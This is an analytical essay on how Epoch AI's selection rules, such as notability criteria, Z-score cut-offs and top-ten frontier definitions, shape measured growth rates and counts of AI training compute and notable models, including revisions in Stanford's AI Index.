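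Whether a rising share of models with compute estimates distorts the measured growth of compute depends on which models lack an estimate. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch attributes this mostly to incomplete data, partly because frontier developers now publish fewer details. If the models without estimates used to be ordinary ones and are now often the largest, the trend will understate growth.

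A similar distortion has probably affected parameter counts. Stanford HAI found that reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and thinks this understates the real growth because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the figures for several of their largest models. Compute is less affected because Epoch can estimate it from hardware or, failing that, from benchmark performance. These estimates are less precise, but leaving out the largest models would probably distort the growth rate more.

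The whole database holds 3,731 models. Epoch AI's *Records*, the page that describes its fields, shows how complete each one is:

| Recorded information | Models | Share of database |
|---|---|---|
| Notability criteria met | 1,128 | 30% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Parameter count | 2,377 | 64% |
| Citations | 1,484 | 40% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |

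A compute trend for notable models can include only those with a compute estimate, so it covers fewer than 1,128 models. Most notable models have no recorded cost estimate, so Epoch must apply the cost criterion to them, if at all, without one.

Coverage also differs by field. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the documentation page on criteria and coverage, lists slightly fewer language models than vision models for 2010 to 2018 (131 against 152), but more than three times as many since 2018 (1,801 against 536). In the 2022 paper, the compute trend line for language ended about 30 times higher than the one for vision, so a shift towards language models raises average compute over time. Much of that shift happened in the field itself and belongs in the trend, but some may come from Epoch's more thorough search for language models.

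### Why counts depend on the rules more than growth rates do

If a rule misses a random half of all systems in every year, the expected slope is unchanged, but every count is half what it should be. Unlike a slope, which a constant gap leaves unchanged, a count changes with every model that a rule admits or excludes.

Stanford's AI Index uses Epoch's data to count notable models by country and year. Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is "not a census of all AI models". Yearly totals often differ from those in the previous edition, and Stanford HAI notes in a footnote that they may, because Epoch continually adds new and historic models. The table compares Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) with the first and revised versions of the 2026 edition, by the date Stanford copied the data.

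| Notable models | 17 March 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2018 | 51 | 37 | 37 |
| Released in 2023 | 105 | 119 | 119 |
| Released in 2024 | 61 | 98 | 98 |
| Released in 2025 | — | 95 | 102 |
| Released in 2025, United States | — | 50 | 59 |
| Released in 2025, China | — | 30 | 35 |
| Released in 2025, South Korea | — | 5 | 8 |

(The yearly totals come from charts of how developers released their models, and may omit a few.)

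In the 2025 edition, the number of notable models fell by 42% between 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible. In the next year's edition, the fall between the same two years was only 18%, which means that much of the original drop came from a delay in recording models. The 2025 edition also showed no notable models from academia in 2024, though Stanford HAI rightly cautioned in a footnote that Epoch had just not identified any yet.

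The 2026 edition had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its first version showed 95 models for 2025, three fewer than for 2024. Stanford HAI raised the figure to 102 in the revised version, which turned the decrease into an increase. However, it left in the statement that 2025 had fewer notable models than 2024.

The higher citation threshold is a likely cause of the drop in the 2018 count from 51 to 37, if Epoch introduced it between the two snapshots. Corrections to individual entries could also have contributed. A reporting delay can't explain the drop, because it would make the later count higher.

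South Korea's count rose from five to eight after its Ministry of Science and ICT asked Stanford for additional verification, and five of the eight models came from a government-sponsored project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). The ministry said the original report had contained omissions (DigitalToday, 2026). That may be true, but if a government checks its own country's total and nobody checks the others, only that country's missing models will be added.

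The United States, the largest producer, had 1.67 times as many notable models as China, the second largest, in the first version and 1.69 times as many in the revised one, because both counts rose by about a sixth. A rule that misses a similar share of models in both countries barely changes the ratio between them, much as a constant gap does not change a slope. South Korea's count rose by 60%, so its position relative to either country depended much more on when Stanford copied the data.

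## How measured growth rates change with the rule

Sevilla and colleagues summarised their results in three doubling times. The ranges come from their bootstrap, and the last column converts each doubling time into the yearly factor that Epoch AI used in later work.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all scales | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5× |
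| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3× |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3× |

The date chosen for the start of deep learning has little effect on the doubling times. Starting the later fit in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time for all systems from 5.6 to 5.7 months. Extending the earlier period to 2011 adds seven systems and shortens its doubling time to 19.6 months, well within the range.

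### A second selection inside the sample

Every system behind these figures had already passed the admission rules. The team then sorted the systems by Z-score, which compares each one with its neighbours, the systems published around the same time:

Z = (log compute − mean log compute of neighbours) / standard deviation of neighbours

Epoch dropped systems with a Z-score below −2 as low outliers. From late 2015 onward, it called systems with a Z-score of at least 0.76 large-scale and the rest regular-scale. If a system's neighbours average 10²⁰ FLOP, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, Epoch would drop the system if it used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP and call it large-scale if it used more than about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

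The team looked at the chart, marked the systems that seemed to stand apart, and then chose both thresholds to reproduce those marks. Because the team made this judgement by eye, the figure of 0.76 is less exact than its two decimal places suggest.

A cut-off like this will classify some systems as large-scale whether or not they form a separate trend. In a bell curve, about 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the paper's fits for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 systems (24%) are above the cut-off, so the group's size is not evidence that it is distinct. The team wrote that it was "not confident in the distinction".

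The Z-score also behaves differently at the end of the data, where systems have no newer neighbours. A system from February 2022 is compared only with older ones, which tended to use less compute. With growth of 0.6 OOMs a year and a window of 1.5 years, the mean used for the newest systems is about 0.45 OOM too low. Some fairly modest recent systems could then count as large-scale and flatten the large-scale trend. The team did not consider this effect. It suggested that undisclosed models, the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of engineering huge training runs, or limited budgets might explain the slower growth.

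The paper is also inconsistent about its own numbers:

| Item | Values in the paper |
|---|---|
| Low outliers | 5 in the text, 7 in a caption |
| Window for neighbours | 1.5 years in the text, 2 years in a table |
| Large-scale systems to 2022 | 16, 19 or 20 |
| Regular-scale systems from 2010 | 72 or 77 |
| Doubling time before 2010 | 21.3 months in the tables, about 20 in the abstract, 18 in the conclusion |

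Most of these differences are harmless, but the discrepancy in the doubling time for regular-scale systems is more serious. The main results give a range of 4.3 to 9.0 months, while a later table gives 5.1 to 6.2 months for the same years. The 72 systems and the 5.7-month doubling time in the main results match a fit that starts in 2012, so the team may have mislabelled the period. However, that fit also has a narrow range, so mislabelling would not explain the wider one.

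### Other thresholds, record-holders and separate domains

Sevilla and colleagues named 13 systems, including DALL-E, PanGu-α and OpenAI Five, that could reasonably be classed as large-scale or not. That is a lot for a large-scale group of at most 20 systems, so they repeated the fit for 2016 to 2022 with lower thresholds.

| Z-score threshold | Large-scale systems | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
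|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6–21.9) | 6.0 months (4.6–8.5) |
| 0.6 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8–19.5) | 6.0 months (4.6–8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3–22.1) | 6.7 months (4.9–9.9) |

The team called the differences small, which is fair given the ranges. But growth in both groups slows at the lowest threshold, even though every threshold is applied to the same 83 systems. This is probably because most of the borderline systems date from 2019 or later. Moving them to the large-scale group removes high points from the end of the regular-scale line and adds low points to the end of the large-scale line. The team did not try a threshold above 0.76.

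The paper also fitted a trend to record-setting systems, those that used more compute than every system before them. It cautioned against relying on this trend because a few outliers can dominate the series, as AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. With both included, the text gives a doubling time of one year for 2016 to 2022, but the table gives 8.5 months. The table is probably right, since its trend line rises from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP in about six years, which implies a doubling every nine months.

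Without the two systems, the doubling time is 7.5 months, close to the 7.2 months for record-setters from 2009 to 2016. Removing them also increases the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because their records had kept later systems off the list. Under this rule, growth slowed little or not at all after 2016, whereas under the Z-score rule, large-scale systems grew much more slowly than the rest.

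Separate fits by domain gave compute doubling times of 6.0 months for vision, 4.8 for language and 6.8 for a mixture of smaller fields. The ranges for vision and language overlap. For games the estimate was 4.5 months, with a range from −4.1 to 35.5. A negative doubling time would mean that compute was shrinking, so the 13 game systems provide almost no information about the growth rate.

### The same dates as OpenAI

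To see why their doubling time was so much longer than the 3.4 months that OpenAI had found, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their data from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, in December 2017. (Their text gives December 2018, but their table and the date of the AlphaZero paper support 2017.)

Over OpenAI's period, 31 milestone systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, and OpenAI's figure lies well within the range of that estimate. The two teams got nearly the same answer with quite different admission rules. OpenAI's result is equivalent to growth of 1.06 OOMs a year, compared with 0.98 for the milestone systems over the same period and 0.63 for the milestone systems up to February 2022. The longer period accounts for about four fifths of the difference between OpenAI's result and the 0.63 figure, and the admission rules and all other factors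 account for the rest.

Splitting the trend also explains part of the gap. The team wrote that either the period or the split was enough to explain it, but the split alone gives only 4.5 months, which leaves more than a month unexplained.

The doubling time for all systems was 3.7 months before December 2017 and 4.5 months after, but 5.7 months overall. The overall figure is longer than either because the lines fitted to the two periods don't meet. The earlier one ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower, and this drop flattens a single line through all the points. Regular-scale systems follow the same pattern, with doubling times of 4.5 months before, 4.2 after and 5.7 overall. Their growth was therefore less steady than the paper's claim that the trend continued "unperturbed" suggests.

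The team considered whether these results showed a single trend that slowed after 2017 or a separate large-scale trend that began in late 2015. It preferred the separate trend for two reasons. First, companies had suddenly become willing to spend far more. For example, AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft II, cost an estimated $12 million. Second, Lyzhov had argued in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that OpenAI's trend had ended by 2018. This is good evidence against extending that trend, but it is equally consistent with a single trend that slowed.

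The project's public summary gives a different impression of the disagreement. In it, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that many analyses based on OpenAI's paper were "biased towards rapid developments" by about a factor of two, and stressed that they had roughly ten times as much data. For the period OpenAI covered, they had only about twice as much, and the extra data hardly changed the result. The criticism is fairer when applied to people who projected the 3.4-month doubling time forward, as Lohn and Musser did in a January 2022 report on future training costs. Their problem was that the five-year trend had ended, which a better sample of the same five years would not have revealed.

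### The 2024 re-analysis

In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. The growth rate fell only from 4.4× to 4.1× a year, which lengthened the doubling time from 5.6 to 5.9 months.

This is the best evidence that the rate for notable models does not depend on a particular set of 98 systems. It doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, though, because the new data also covered two more years, and the effects of the extra years and models could have partly cancelled out.

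Changing the rule within the new database had a larger effect. Epoch AI replaced the Z-score definition of the largest models with a simpler one, which counts a model as frontier if it is among the ten largest by training compute when it comes out.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year (90% range) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
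| Large-scale, by the 2022 Z-score rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× (3.4–4.0) | 6.4 months |
| Frontier, by the top-ten rule | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 months |

The Z-score rule and the top-ten rule are both meant to pick out the largest models, but the ranges of their growth estimates do not overlap. Over ten years, the difference between growth of 3.7× and 5.3× per year compounds to a factor of about 36. Epoch AI preferred the top-ten rule because it was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and closer to what the researchers intuitively considered the frontier.

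Language models grew fastest because they started far below the largest systems in other fields and caught up around 2020. After that, the largest language models grew at about the same rate as the overall frontier. Selecting models more narrowly can give an even higher rate. The five flagship GPT models grew by 10.9× a year (range 4.0 to 62.6), compared with 5.3× for OpenAI's top models in general.

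The choice of rule also affects forecasts. Up to June 2020, the compute used by notable models in the 2024 database had grown by 3.2× a year, and that used by frontier models by 6.9×. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth from that level at these two rates would give roughly 2 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2023. Epoch AI estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used 5 × 10²⁵. A forecaster with the same data could have been too low by a factor of almost three or too high by a factor of five, depending on the rule they picked.

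### How a top-ten rule can steepen the trend

Part of the difference between 4.1× and 5.3× may come from the top-ten rule itself, though this is an inference that Epoch AI did not test. As the database records more models per year, the top ten become a smaller share of them and fall further out in the tail of the distribution.

Suppose that log compute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, and that typical compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year, or 4.0×. At first the top ten come from 20 recent models, so they are the upper half and average 0.8 OOM above the mean. Fourteen years later they come from 200, so they are the top 5% and average 2.1 OOMs above it. This adds about 0.09 OOM a year to the slope and raises measured growth to 4.9× a year, although typical compute still grows by 4.0×.

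A tenfold increase is realistic, since the number of notable base models with compute estimates grew by 18% a year, which comes to about tenfold in 14 years. If developers actually trained ten times as many models, the largest ones did pull further ahead, and the steeper slope correctly describes the record-setting models. The slope is misleading only to the extent that Epoch AI got better at finding models and estimating their compute.

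Epoch AI tested every cutoff from the top five to the top 20 and found growth of between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. This check can't rule out the effect, because any fixed number of places becomes a smaller share of a growing sample. In the invented example, a top-five rule would give 4.7×, close to the top-ten result. A better test would take a fixed share of each year's models, such as the largest 10%. The Z-score rule nearly does this, and it gave the slower rate of 3.7×.

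### Two AlphaGo systems and the slowdown after 2018

Epoch AI also found that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, but the estimated growth rate after the slowdown depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. Frontier compute grew by 4.2× a year (3.6–4.9) without them and 3.3× (2.8–4.1) with them.

Epoch AI excluded both systems because they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data, which made them unusual examples of machine learning. Including them barely changes the slope over the whole period since 2010, because they fall near the middle of it. When the researchers break the trend line at 2018, however, the two systems fall right beside the break, so they steepen the line before it and flatten the line after it.

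The 3.3× figure also assumes that the two lines meet at the break. If the trend can jump as well as bend, recent growth is 4.35× a year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.8× without them. With those systems included, the version with a jump fits better by Epoch AI's main measure, which penalises extra complexity. The researchers settled on about 4× a year for recent frontier growth but said they were not confident in the interpretation. They recommended 4× to 5× for recent growth in general.

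### Current estimates and the meaning of "frontier"

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. An Epoch AI summary page gives a 90% range of 4× to 6×. In September 2025, Epoch AI's main data page gave a rate of 4.4× a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. The higher figure does not by itself mean that growth has sped up, because it covers only the largest language models and a later period.

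The summary page also lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5× a year, the record should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either the trend has slowed, or developers have trained larger models without publishing enough to estimate their compute, or the page is out of date. The most recent part of the trend is therefore the least certain.

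In a separate analysis of what drives growth at the frontier, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown by 4.17× a year since 2018, with 80% of bootstrap results between 3.74× and 4.62×. The rate was similar for the top 5, 10 or 15 models and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. Chip speed grew by 1.41× a year, the number of chips by 1.69× and training time by 1.53×, which multiply to about 3.6×. This is lower than the direct estimate because of a small selection effect: developers do not all publish the same details, so each of the three rates came from a different set of models. When the researchers used only models with all three figures, they got 4.27×, in line with the direct estimate.

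Epoch AI defines "frontier model" differently across its pages. Its dashboard, its study of training times and the "Frontier model" field in its documentation all use the top five, and the field marks 138 of 3,731 models. The documentation's overview, in a June 2026 copy, uses the top ten, as did the main data page in July 2026. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also uses the top ten for its estimate that training costs have grown by 2.4× a year since 2016. In the 2024 data, the choice barely affects the growth rate, which is 5.32× for the top five and 5.27× for the top ten. It does affect which models carry the label, since a model that ranked seventh at its release is a frontier model only under the top-ten definition.
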